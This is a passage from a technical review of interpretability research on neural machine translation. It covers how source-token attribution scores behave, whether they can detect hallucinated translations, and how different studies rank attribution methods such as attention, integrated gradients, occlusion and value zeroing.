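| 3 | falls slightly | rises slightly | falls slightly |
| 4 (only with more data) | little change | falls slowly | falls slowly |

Most of the change happens in the first stage. The blog post hypothesizes that the model first learns something simple, such as word-by-word translation, and then learns to use broader context. That would explain why entropy falls and then rises.

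Voita and colleagues examined when the model settles on which tokens to use by computing the KL divergence between the relevance distributions of the final model and those of earlier versions. The distributions were very close to the final ones after about 20,000 batches, although the model trained on 1 million pairs ran for about 57,000. (The blog post gives 12,000 instead of 20,000.) Early output positions changed the most and reached high accuracy first. If either of two models has not finished training, a difference in their source shares may only reflect how far each has got.

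### Do hallucinations have a low source share?

A hallucinated translation is often fluent but unrelated to the source. If the model ignores the source when it hallucinates, the source share should fall. Ferrando and colleagues tested this with ALTI+ by disturbing the prefix of their German–English model with the unknown-word token. They counted a case as a hallucination if the original translation scored at least 20 BLEU and the disturbed one at most 3. In these cases, the model largely ignored the source.

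This experiment and the random-prefix experiment both alter the prefix, so they may partly create the effect they measure. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, altered the source instead. They misspelled or randomly capitalized words in an English sentence, or inserted a token at its start, and kept the cases in which the Chinese translation changed almost completely. In 2,200 such cases, the source share, computed with the relevance rules that Voita and colleagues had used, was about 0.1 higher than for the original sentences.

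Xu and colleagues found two other signs of hallucination. The relevance was concentrated on a small part of the source, mostly near the beginning, and it stayed in nearly the same place from one output token to the next, whereas in a normal translation it moves through the source sentence as the output grows. They measured this shift with the cosine similarity between the source relevance of adjacent groups of output tokens. The mean similarity was more than two standard deviations higher in hallucinations than in normal translations, even among fluent outputs without repetition. When computed from attention weights instead, the similarity was lower in fluent hallucinations than in normal translations.

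The two sets of results don't necessarily conflict. The prefix got more relevance in experiments that disturbed the prefix. The other experiments disturbed the source, and a misspelled or inserted token that misleads the model is still part of the source. A high source share therefore means only that something in the source mattered, not that the model used the right part of it or all of it.

Xu and colleagues trained a small classifier, with fewer than 400 parameters, on the position and movement of the relevance. They tested it on hallucinations that arose without artificial disturbances and that bilingual annotators had labelled. Its AUC was 91.4 on German–English and 96.5 on English–Chinese. AUC is the chance, in percent, that the classifier ranks a random hallucination as more suspicious than a random other translation, so guessing would score 50. The same classifier trained on attention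 weights scored 70.1 and 68.6. Removing the movement features lowered the relevance-based scores to 76.6 and 80.0.

### Source share as a detector

Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, were the first to test source share on hallucinations that arose naturally. They used an existing set of 3,415 German–English translations, in which human annotators had labelled 323 as hallucinations and 1,044 as containing less severe errors. They averaged the ALTI+ source share over each translation's output tokens and treated a low average as a sign of hallucination.

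The table compares this with the average log-probability that the model gave its own output and with three external models. COMET-QE estimates translation quality, LaBSE compares the meanings of sentences across languages, and XNLI judges whether the source and the translation imply each other. Precision is the share of flagged translations that are hallucinations, at a threshold that catches 90% of all hallucinations.

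| Detector | Precision, fully detached | Precision, all | AUC, fully detached | AUC, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaBSE | 70.3 | 25.9 | 98.5 | 91.7 |
| ALTI+ source share | 67.4 | 12.5 | 98.7 | 84.9 |
| XNLI | 60.4 | 24.1 | 98.7 | 90.9 |
| Log-probability | 31.0 | 13.9 | 93.5 | 83.0 |
| COMET-QE | 6.0 | 14.2 | 66.1 | 70.2 |

For translations with no connection to the source, source share had twice the precision of log-probability and nearly matched the best external model. It was a poor filter for hallucinations in general. To catch 90% of them, a user would have to flag about 2,300 of the 3,415 translations, with a precision of 12.5%, compared with 9.5% from flagging every translation. Dale and colleagues attribute the difference to averaging, since a few invented words have little effect on the mean over a long sentence.

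Hallucinations would be harder to detect in ordinary output. They are far more common in this set because ten other detectors had selected its 3,415 translations from 1.8 million as suspicious. When Xu and colleagues ran their classifier on 10,000 news sentences and checked the 20 most suspicious translations by hand, 45% were hallucinations. Requiring agreement with a second detector raised precision to 83% or 89%, depending on which one, but left only 12 or 9 flagged sentences.

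Dale and colleagues also used source share to repair translations. They generated ten alternatives for each translation using dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network, and kept the one with the highest source share. For 200 source sentences, annotators judged 20% of the original translations correct, compared with 49% of those chosen by source share, 54% by COMET-QE and 56% by LaBSE. Source share reduced hallucinations about as much as COMET-QE but left more of the other errors. This makes sense because a bad translation can still draw heavily on the source.

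*HalOmi* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2023), a later dataset, weakens the case for source share as a general detector. Professional translators labeled the output of a 600-million-parameter NLLB model in 18 translation directions. Averaged over these directions, log-probability was the most reliable of the earlier detectors for whole sentences, and source share lost its advantage. Dale and colleagues conclude that the earlier result had depended on a single language pair. A detector based on unusual attention patterns performed close to chance.

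Token contributions did better at two other tasks. To find omissions, Dale and colleagues measured how much each source token contributed to the translation on average. Tokens that contribute little are likely to be missing from the output, and this measure was the best detector of omissions. ALTI+ also did better than log-probability at identifying which words in a translation were hallucinated, and combining the two worked better than either alone. ALTI+ tended to flag words near the ends of sentences, and log-probability words near the beginnings. This is probably partly because the source's share of the contributions falls over the course of a translation, so a fixed threshold will flag late words more often than early ones even in a good translation. Comparing each word with the average for its position might help.

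A few of their English–Spanish examples show that the scores of correct and incorrect translations overlap. A faulty timestamp translated as a sentence about social security law had a source share of 0.23, and an interjection translated as "Why don't you do it?" had 0.37. But a correct translation of "Jeez" had 0.58, the same as a translation of "Bye" with an invented "amigo".

The relation between source share and hallucination also varies among decoder-only language models. *Analyzing Context Contributions in LLM-based Machine Translation* found that low source contributions coincided with hallucinations in Tower, a model specialized for translation, but not in the general-purpose Llama 2. A source-share threshold that detects hallucinations in one model may therefore fail in another.

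### Translating into Zulu and Xhosa

Ferrando and colleagues applied ALTI+ to M2M-100 translating between English and Spanish, French, Zulu and Xhosa. Spanish and French each have more than 100 million sentence pairs of available training data, while Zulu and Xhosa each have less than 1 million. The source share was much lower for translation from English into Zulu and Xhosa than for the other directions, including from Zulu and Xhosa into English. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that a prefix in a language the model knows poorly acts like a disturbed prefix and makes the model rely less on the source, but they say this needs more research.

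The human labels in *HalOmi* fit this account. NLLB hallucinated more often when translating from English into Kashmiri, Manipuri and Yoruba than when translating from those languages into English. The reverse was true for the high-resource languages, such as German and Spanish. This support is only indirect, because the languages and the model differ from those in the ALTI+ experiment.

Tokenization could also lower the source share. Zulu and Xhosa build long words from many parts, and a multilingual tokenizer probably splits them into more pieces than French words. The later pieces of a word depend heavily on the earlier ones, as they did in the name "Burtone". A model could therefore have a low average source share in Zulu while translating every word from the source. Comparing only the first piece of each word would separate this effect from a real drop in the model's reliance on the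 source.

M2M-100 also receives a tag indicating the language. The tag's contribution was nearly constant across the output but fell for names such as "Mr. Williams" and for English loanwords such as "hobby", which look much the same in many languages.

### Is the end-of-sentence token the most used or nearly empty?

When Voita and colleagues added up the relevance of each source position over a whole translation, the end-of-sentence token had by far the most. The punctuation mark and the word just before it also had high relevance. They suggest that these tokens give the model information about how far away the end is, or about the tone of the sentence. Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern for English–Chinese, where the end-of-sentence token had 11.2% of the source relevance in ordinary translations. In a sentence of 30 tokens, an even share would be about 3%.

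Methods that measure vectors attribute almost nothing to the end-of-sentence token. In the German–English models described earlier, its value vector was close to zero, and ALTI+ gave it almost no share in cross-attention. Ferrando and colleagues found similar value vectors in M2M-100.

Differences between the models seem unlikely to explain this, because each method gave the same result in two quite different models. The relevance result appeared in an English–French model trained on 1 million pairs and an English–Chinese model trained on 18 million. The short value vectors appeared in a small German–English model and a large multilingual one. However, none of these studies applied both methods to the same model, and Ferrando and Costa-jussà found that the choice between the end-of-sentence token and the final punctuation mark can depend on the random starting weights.

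A better explanation is that a token can affect the prediction without supplying any content, by changing where attention goes. For one head, let $m_j$ be the raw score of source position $j$ before the softmax, $\alpha_j$ its attention weight, $v_j$ its value vector and $o = \sum_j \alpha_j v_j$ the head's output. For the end-of-sentence token $E$, the derivative is

$$\frac{\partial o}{\partial m_E} = \alpha_E\,(v_E - o) \approx -\alpha_E\, o \quad \text{if } v_E \approx 0$$

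Raising the token's score shrinks what the head takes from the other source tokens. If the token has 90% of the weight, removing it from the softmax would make their contributions ten times as large. Vector lengths and ALTI+ can't measure this effect because they treat the attention weights as fixed. Relevance propagation can, because it also passes relevance back through the softmax.

The size of the credit is questionable, however. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.2 to a content word and 0.8 to the end-of-sentence token. Raw scores of 0 and 1.39 produce these weights, and so do −1.39 and 0, because adding a constant to all the scores doesn't change the softmax output. But the approximation that Voita and colleagues use for the softmax multiplies each derivative by the raw score. When it divides the relevance of the content word's weight between the two raw scores, the end-of-sentence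 token gets 10% in the first case and 90% in the second, although the model behaves identically in both. A high relevance score for the token is therefore weak evidence that it controls the volume, even though the derivative shows that it can.

Averaging may further inflate the end-of-sentence token's score. Before summing over the output, Voita and colleagues divided each source token's relevance at each step by the source share at that step, so a step where the source hardly matters counts as much as one where it decides the word. Suppose the end-of-sentence token has a relevance of 0.04 at a step where the source share is 0.8, and 0.1 at a step where it is 0.2. Its normalized scores are 5% and 50%, which average 27.5%, but it received only 14% of all the source relevance. The normalization magnifies steps where decoders rely on the prefix, which is also where they put the most weight on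 this token.

A source token can also affect the prediction through the encoder outputs at other positions. Relevance propagation includes this influence because it scores the token in the input, while the value vectors describe only the encoder output at the token's own position. ALTI+ scores for the whole model include it too, but ALTI+ cross-attention shares don't.

Two interventions on one trained model would help to separate these explanations. The first would set the end-of-sentence token's value vector to zero in cross-attention and leave the attention weights unchanged. If the token carries no content, the predictions should barely change. The second would remove the token from the cross-attention softmax, so that its weight goes to the other source positions. If the token controls how much the decoder takes from the source, predictions should change noticeably, especially for words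 like "gentlemen" that the prefix already makes likely. If neither intervention has much effect, the token's high relevance comes from the encoder or from the method itself.

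## Which attribution methods do better when tested?

Relevance propagation gives the end-of-sentence token more credit than any other source position, while ALTI+ gives it almost none in cross-attention. Researchers need a way to rank methods that disagree this much, but the erasure tests they use for classifiers are harder to apply to translation.

A translation of 20 tokens consists of 20 predictions, each with its own attribution scores. Researchers can test one prediction at a time with the prefix fixed, but the prefix may make the next word obvious whatever they delete from the source, as "ladies and" does for "gentlemen". They can also delete source words and let the model translate again from scratch, but then later words may change only because an earlier one did.

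There is usually more than one acceptable next word, so a fall in one word's probability may only mean that a synonym has become more likely. For this reason, *SyntaxShap* (2024), which covers attribution for language models, proposes tests that use the ten most likely next words as well as the top one. Removing words also creates sentences unlike those the model saw in training, so its prediction may change because the input is strange and not because an important word is gone.

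### Deleting the important words

In *Towards Understanding Neural Machine Translation with Word Importance*, He, Tu and colleagues (2019) computed integrated gradients for every pair of source and output words, with zero vectors as the baseline, and added up each source word's scores over the whole output. They then altered the highest-scoring source words by deleting them, setting their embeddings to zero, or replacing them with other words of the same part of speech, which leaves a grammatical but nonsensical sentence. Finally, they had the model translate the altered sentences and measured how much the BLEU score fell.

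In Chinese–English translation with a Transformer, altering five words chosen by integrated gradients lowered BLEU by over four points more than altering five random words, and by about one point more than altering the five words with the most attention. Choosing nouns, verbs and adjectives, or words that were frequent in the training data, worked only slightly better than choosing at random. Integrated gradients also did best with a recurrent model and in five other translation directions.

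Setting embeddings to zero could favour integrated gradients, which uses zero vectors as its baseline. But integrated gradients also came first in the deletion and replacement tests, so this can't be the whole explanation. Its one-point lead over attention is less convincing, because He and colleagues took the attention weights from the last decoder layer. In the six-layer German–English model described earlier, that layer gave the worst word alignments.

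They also scored each word by how much BLEU fell when they masked that word alone. These scores beat integrated gradients when they masked one word, as expected, because the score and the test are then the same measurement. Integrated gradients did better when they masked two or more words. The damage from masking two words together differs from the sum of the damage from masking each one, so the independence assumption behind erasure tests fails here.

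A more basic limit is that the test only measures which source words matter to the translation as a whole. He and colleagues add up each source word's scores over the output, so the result would be the same if the columns of every map were shuffled and each score belonged to the wrong output word. BLEU also gives some source words more weight than others, because losing a word that needs three words in the translation lowers the score more than losing one that needs a single word. On Chinese–English, source words with at least two output words made up 8.7% of the words but received 14.6% of the importance.

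He and colleagues tested attribution methods on a task with a clearer right answer, detecting source words that a Transformer had failed to translate properly. Ten annotators found 553 such words in 500 Chinese sentences. An accurate method should give these words low scores, because they should have contributed little to the output. Flagging the lowest-scoring 15% of words gave an F1 score of 0.34 for integrated gradients, 0.19 for masking one word at a time and 0.12 for attention. These F1 scores are low, but the test doesn't depend on damaging the input.

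### Training a substitute model

In *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Neural Machine Translation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2020) tested each prediction separately, including those that depend on the prefix. At every step, they took the highest-scoring source word and prefix word and checked whether these two were enough to predict the model's choice. To explain the prediction "gentlemen", a good method might pick "Kollegen" and "ladies".

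The obvious way to check an attribution method is to blank out the words it didn't select and run the original model. Li and colleagues tried this and got very poor results. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability. A perplexity of 10 means the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. With the words that one method selected, perplexity was 13,400, worse than the 8,876 that uniform random guessing from the vocabulary would give. The model had learned to translate whole sentences and handled fragments badly.

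They therefore trained a new, smaller model $Q$ on the fragments. Let $W_t^k$ be the top $k$ source words and the top $k$ prefix words at step $t$, and let $\hat{y}_t$ be the word that the translation model considers most likely. The score of an attribution method is

$$\min_{Q}\; -\mathbb{E}\left[\log Q(\hat{y}_t \mid W_t^k)\right]$$

estimated on held-out sentences. A low value means that the selected words contain most of what one needs to predict the translation model's choice. The minimum should cover every possible model, which is impossible, so Li and colleagues tried a feed-forward, a recurrent and a self-attention network. All three ranked the methods in the same order. These are the perplexities for a German–English Transformer with $k = 1$:

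| Method | Original model, other words blanked | Substitute model (self-attention) |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 54.3 | 5.5 |
| Gradient norm | 193.4 | 10.8 |
| Attention weights | 196.9 | 13.9 |
| Gradient · embedding (dot product) | 13,400 | 119.5 |

The substitute models ranked the methods in this order on all six translation datasets, the largest of which had 40.8 million sentence pairs. Their ranking was also more stable than the blanked original model's. When Li and colleagues drew 1,000 random test sets, each 1% of the original size, the self-attention substitute reproduced the full ranking 99.8% of the time, compared with 53% for the blanked original model. Using more than two words per side improved the predictions only a little.

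The unsmoothed dot product also did badly in Ding and colleagues' alignment test. Li and colleagues didn't smooth the gradients, so their result is weak evidence about the smoothed version.

Occlusion's first place is harder to interpret. Li and colleagues suggest that occlusion may do well because it finds more regular patterns. It produced 1.62 million distinct combinations of source word, prefix word and output word, compared with 2.62 million for the dot product. Regular patterns are easier for a substitute to learn, but they aren't necessarily faithful. As with word alignment, a procedure that always picked the dictionary equivalent of the next word, along with the last word written, would probably score well without using the translation model.

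The comparison with attention is also uneven, because only the other three methods compute their scores for the word that the model chose.

### Giving the maps to a student

Nourbakhsh and colleagues tested more methods than either of these studies. They reasoned that a good explanation should help someone predict what a model will do, and they used a new translation model, the student, in place of the person. The attribution maps come from a trained model, the teacher. The student trains from scratch on sentence pairs and their maps, and at test time it translates the source using the source and the map. Methods are ranked by how much their maps raise the student's BLEU score.

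The teachers were MarianMT, with 74 million parameters, and mBART, a multilingual model with 610 million. The students had MarianMT's architecture and learned from 220,000 sentence pairs for each language pair (German, French and Arabic into English). Six of the eight attribution methods were gradient methods or close relatives, including DeepLIFT, which compares a network's activations with those for a reference input and passes the differences back layer by layer. The other two were attention weights and value zeroing, both averaged over layers.

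Nourbakhsh and colleagues combined each map $E$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 for every output token, with the raw scores $A$ that enter the softmax in each of the student's attention heads. They tried four operations:

$$A + E, \qquad A \odot E, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}(A + E), \qquad E$$

Multiplication nearly always worked best and averaging worst. The table shows how many BLEU points the students gained from multiplying the maps into the encoder's self-attention. Without maps, the students scored about 26 BLEU for German, 27 for French and 41 for Arabic.

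| Method | MarianMT: German | French | Arabic | mBART: German | French | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | +20.0 | +28.8 | +25.6 | +12.9 | +32.6 | +32.7 |
| Value zeroing | +19.9 | +27.1 | +27.9 | +25.3 | +35.9 | +33.7 |
| Layer gradient × activation | +11.8 | +15.1 | +16.7 | +6.2 | +15.8 | +18.9 |
| Integrated gradients | +9.6 | +13.1 | +13.4 | +2.7 | +10.4 | +12.8 |
| DeepLIFT | +8.3 | +10.7 | +13.4 | +2.4 | +11.0 | +13.6 |
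| Saliency | +8.0 | +10.9 | +13.4 | +2.3 | +10.9 | +13.8 |
| Input × gradient | +7.9 | +10.6 | +13.2 | +2.1 | +10.4 | +13.0 |
| GradientSHAP | +3.3 | +6.5 | +7.3 | −1.2 | +5.6 | +7.6 |

Layer gradient × activation, computed at the encoder output, beat every method that takes gradients back to the embeddings. This fits the earlier argument that gradients pick up noise passing back through the encoder, but it could also mean that scores for encoder output positions were more useful to the student than scores for input words. Feeding the attribution maps to only four of the student's eight heads made little difference.

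With mBART, the results for attention depended heavily on the operation. For German, attention maps lowered the student's score by one or two points with addition, averaging and replacement, but raised it by 12.9 with multiplication. Nourbakhsh and colleagues found that mBART's attention weights concentrate on the last source token regardless of the output word, much as other translation models attend to finalizing tokens. After scaling, that token scores 1 in most columns, and the informative differences between the other tokens are small.

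The softmax may explain why multiplication could still recover them. If a map replaces the raw scores and gives one of 20 positions a score of 1 and the others 0, that position gets a weight of $e/(e+19)$, or 12.5%, compared with 5% for an even split. Addition has a similar limit, since the map can't multiply the ratio between two weights by more than 2.7. With multiplication, the student can learn large raw scores that magnify small differences in the map. The ranking of the operations therefore probably reflects the softmax more than the maps, and a method's rank can depend on how the student receives its map.

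### A source-by-output table inside the encoder

An encoder head has a $J \times J$ table of raw scores, one for each pair of source positions. An attribution map is $J \times T$, with one row per source token and one column per output token. The 2026 paper applies its operations cell by cell and doesn't discuss the mismatch in size. *Quantifying the Overlap* (Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and Schommer, 2025), an earlier study with the same design, pads the map with zeros to the size of the attention table.

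Padding gives the two tables the same size, but their columns mean different things. For example, the German sentence "Ich habe das Buch gelesen" translates to "I have read the book", with one token per word. "Gelesen" (read) is the fifth source word and "read" is the third output word, so the map has a high score in row 5, column 3. In the encoder, that cell controls how much "gelesen" attends to the third *source* word, "das". The map therefore makes "gelesen" attend more to an article that has no special relation to it.

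This makes no sense as a guide to which source words belong together, yet it produced the gains in the table. The student was probably using the map as a plan of the output. The vector at each source position contains information about that position, so a student can learn that when "gelesen" attends to position 3, its translation belongs in third place. A row with several high scores would mark a word that needs several output tokens, and the first column of zeros would mark the end of the translation.

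The maps rarely helped in cross-attention, although it would be the natural place for them because it already relates output positions to source positions. The largest gains were 2.8 BLEU points for German, 4.7 for French and 2.1 for Arabic, all with multiplication. Replacing the student's own cross-attention scores with the maps lowered the Arabic result by 26 or 27 points for six of the eight methods.

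Nourbakhsh and colleagues say the cause is hard to pinpoint. They suspect that the student's translation drifts away from the reference while the map stays aligned with the reference. If the student writes one extra word early on, every later step gets the scores for the wrong output token. The encoder avoids this problem because it uses the whole map at once, before the student has written anything.

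### Maps that contain the answer

At test time, the student receives a map that the teacher produced while reading the reference translation. Nourbakhsh and colleagues call this an oracle setting and treat the BLEU scores only as relative indicators of quality. But the reference leaking into the maps also affects the ranking. A method can rank higher because its maps contain more information about the reference, even if they don't reflect how the teacher works.

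In one of their examples, the German is "Ich dachte, dass es damit beendet wäre", and the reference is "I thought that would be the end of it". Without a map, the student wrote "I thought it was finished". The MarianMT teacher's own translation was "I thought it was over". With a value-zeroing map from that teacher, the student wrote "I thought this might be the end of it". The German doesn't require the noun phrase "the end of it", and the teacher didn't use it. The student presumably inferred from the map that "beendet" (finished) corresponds to several output tokens.

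Nourbakhsh and colleagues tested two kinds of map that contained no attribution. Random maps lowered the student's BLEU by 2.1 to 2.9 points, and nearly diagonal maps lowered it by 2.9 to 4.2 points. Neither kind contains the reference's word order, so these tests show that a map must contain real information to help, but they don't show that the information must come from the teacher's internal computation.

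In another experiment, they replaced the reference with the teacher's own translation, both to compute the maps and to score the student. This is closer to a test of faithfulness, because the student has to reproduce what the teacher did. Students without maps scored much higher than before, between 53 and 59 BLEU, perhaps because a model's translations are simpler than human ones. The best maps raised this to 75 for German and 83 for French and Arabic. Attention and value zeroing led again, and GradientSHAP was last. But the maps still came from the output that the student had to predict, so the leak remains.

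That experiment also casts some doubt on the finer differences between methods. Saliency and input × gradient gave almost the same results in every column of the table above. But when the student had to reproduce the teacher's French–English translations, saliency maps with multiplication gave 73.4 BLEU and input × gradient maps 62.2. With addition, both gave about 53.6, no better than using no map, while integrated gradients gave 70.7. It looks as if some students learned to use the maps and others didn't. Nourbakhsh and colleagues report one score per setting, without a spread over repeated training runs.

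### Maps made from grammar

The strongest evidence about the leak comes from the 2025 study. It used three attribution methods and reduced each map to zeros and ones by keeping only the highest-scoring output token for each source token. The students then multiplied their encoder attention scores by these binary maps. Nourbakhsh and colleagues compared the maps with others they made without a translation model. They tagged the source and the reference with a grammar tool and put a 1 wherever a source token and an output token had the same tag. The tags were parts of speech, dependency labels (grammatical roles such as subject) or types of named entity.

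| Language pair | No map | Saliency | Attention | Value zeroing | Part of speech | Dependency | Named entity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French–English | 28.79 | 30.02 | 40.00 | 39.95 | 43.46 | 37.67 | 27.80 |
| Spanish–Italian | 29.05 | 29.07 | 36.74 | 38.40 | 40.57 | 38.23 | 29.04 |
| German–English | 16.85 | 16.74 | 22.41 | 23.69 | 21.05 | 15.14 | 15.41 |
| English–Danish | 13.93 | 15.43 | 38.67 | 26.35 | 21.94 | 13.82 | 11.60 |

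For French–English and Spanish–Italian, part-of-speech maps helped the student more than any attribution method did. These maps can't be faithful to a translation model, because they were made without one. They contain the grammatical pattern of the reference, such as where its nouns and verbs fall. A large gain on this test therefore doesn't prove that a map describes the teacher.

The two kinds of map aren't strictly comparable, because an attribution map keeps one output token per source token, while a part-of-speech map links a source noun to every noun in the reference. The part-of-speech maps therefore have more ones and may pass on more information. For German–English and English–Danish, attention and value zeroing still did better than the part-of-speech maps. They must have provided information beyond word classes, probably which source word goes with which output word.

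Nourbakhsh and colleagues also measured the overlap between maps as the percentage of cells marked in one map that are also marked in the other. Attention and value zeroing overlapped by 57% to 67%, but saliency and value zeroing overlapped by only 14% to 16%. Saliency covered more of the part-of-speech matches than value zeroing in all four language pairs, yet its maps barely helped the students. Nourbakhsh and colleagues think saliency's other marks add noise.

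### Easy maps to copy

To find out why some maps helped more than others, Nourbakhsh and colleagues trained another small Transformer, the Attributor, to predict a teacher's map from the source and target sentences alone. For each output token, they checked how many of the three highest-scoring source tokens the Attributor got right. Across the eight methods, this overlap correlated with the student's BLEU at 0.88 to 0.97, depending on the language pair and the operation. The KL divergence between the predicted and real maps correlated more weakly with BLEU, at 0.27 to 0.56.

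They conclude that a student benefits most from maps that a Transformer can reproduce. The pattern is plausible, but the exact figures don't mean much, because each correlation covers only eight methods and attention and value zeroing are well ahead of the rest. The pattern could also mean that the test favours maps that follow from the two sentences, such as word alignments, since the Attributor has no access to the teacher's internal states. A map that recorded a quirk of the teacher, such as a tendency to take gender from a nearby noun, would be hard to predict and so would count against the method that found it, even if the map were right.

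Training a student on the links that the word aligner fast_align finds between the source and the reference could provide the missing control. If students gained about as much from these links as from attention maps, the test would be measuring how well each method recovers word alignment.

### Why the rankings disagree

Attention did worse than integrated gradients in 2019 and worse than occlusion and the gradient norm in 2020, but better than every gradient method in 2026. The results differ partly because the studies used different versions of attention. He and colleagues took one layer, while Nourbakhsh and colleagues averaged over all layers and heads, a method that also gave nearly the best agreement with measured importance in speech models. The tests also differed. Masking words and measuring BLEU shows which source words the model needs, whereas the student model benefits from information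 about which source word goes with which output word, and averaged cross-attention is well suited to providing it.

Occlusion did best in the substitute-model test but is missing from the student test. Nourbakhsh and colleagues left out most perturbation methods because they take too long to run on hundreds of thousands of sentences, so occlusion, which has the most direct claim to faithfulness, hasn't been compared with attention and value zeroing under the same conditions. Integrated gradients beat attention at finding important source words, but a better choice of layer might erase the difference. The results at the bottom of the rankings are more consistent. The unsmoothed dot product came last on every dataset that Li and colleagues used, and GradientSHAP produced the smallest gains for both teachers and all three language pairs.

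Only the substitute-model test included the prefix. It took the top words from the source and the prefix separately, so a method that assigned far too much importance to the source would have scored the same as one that got the balance right. As a result, none of these comparisons tested the share of importance assigned to the source, which the hallucination detectors rely on.
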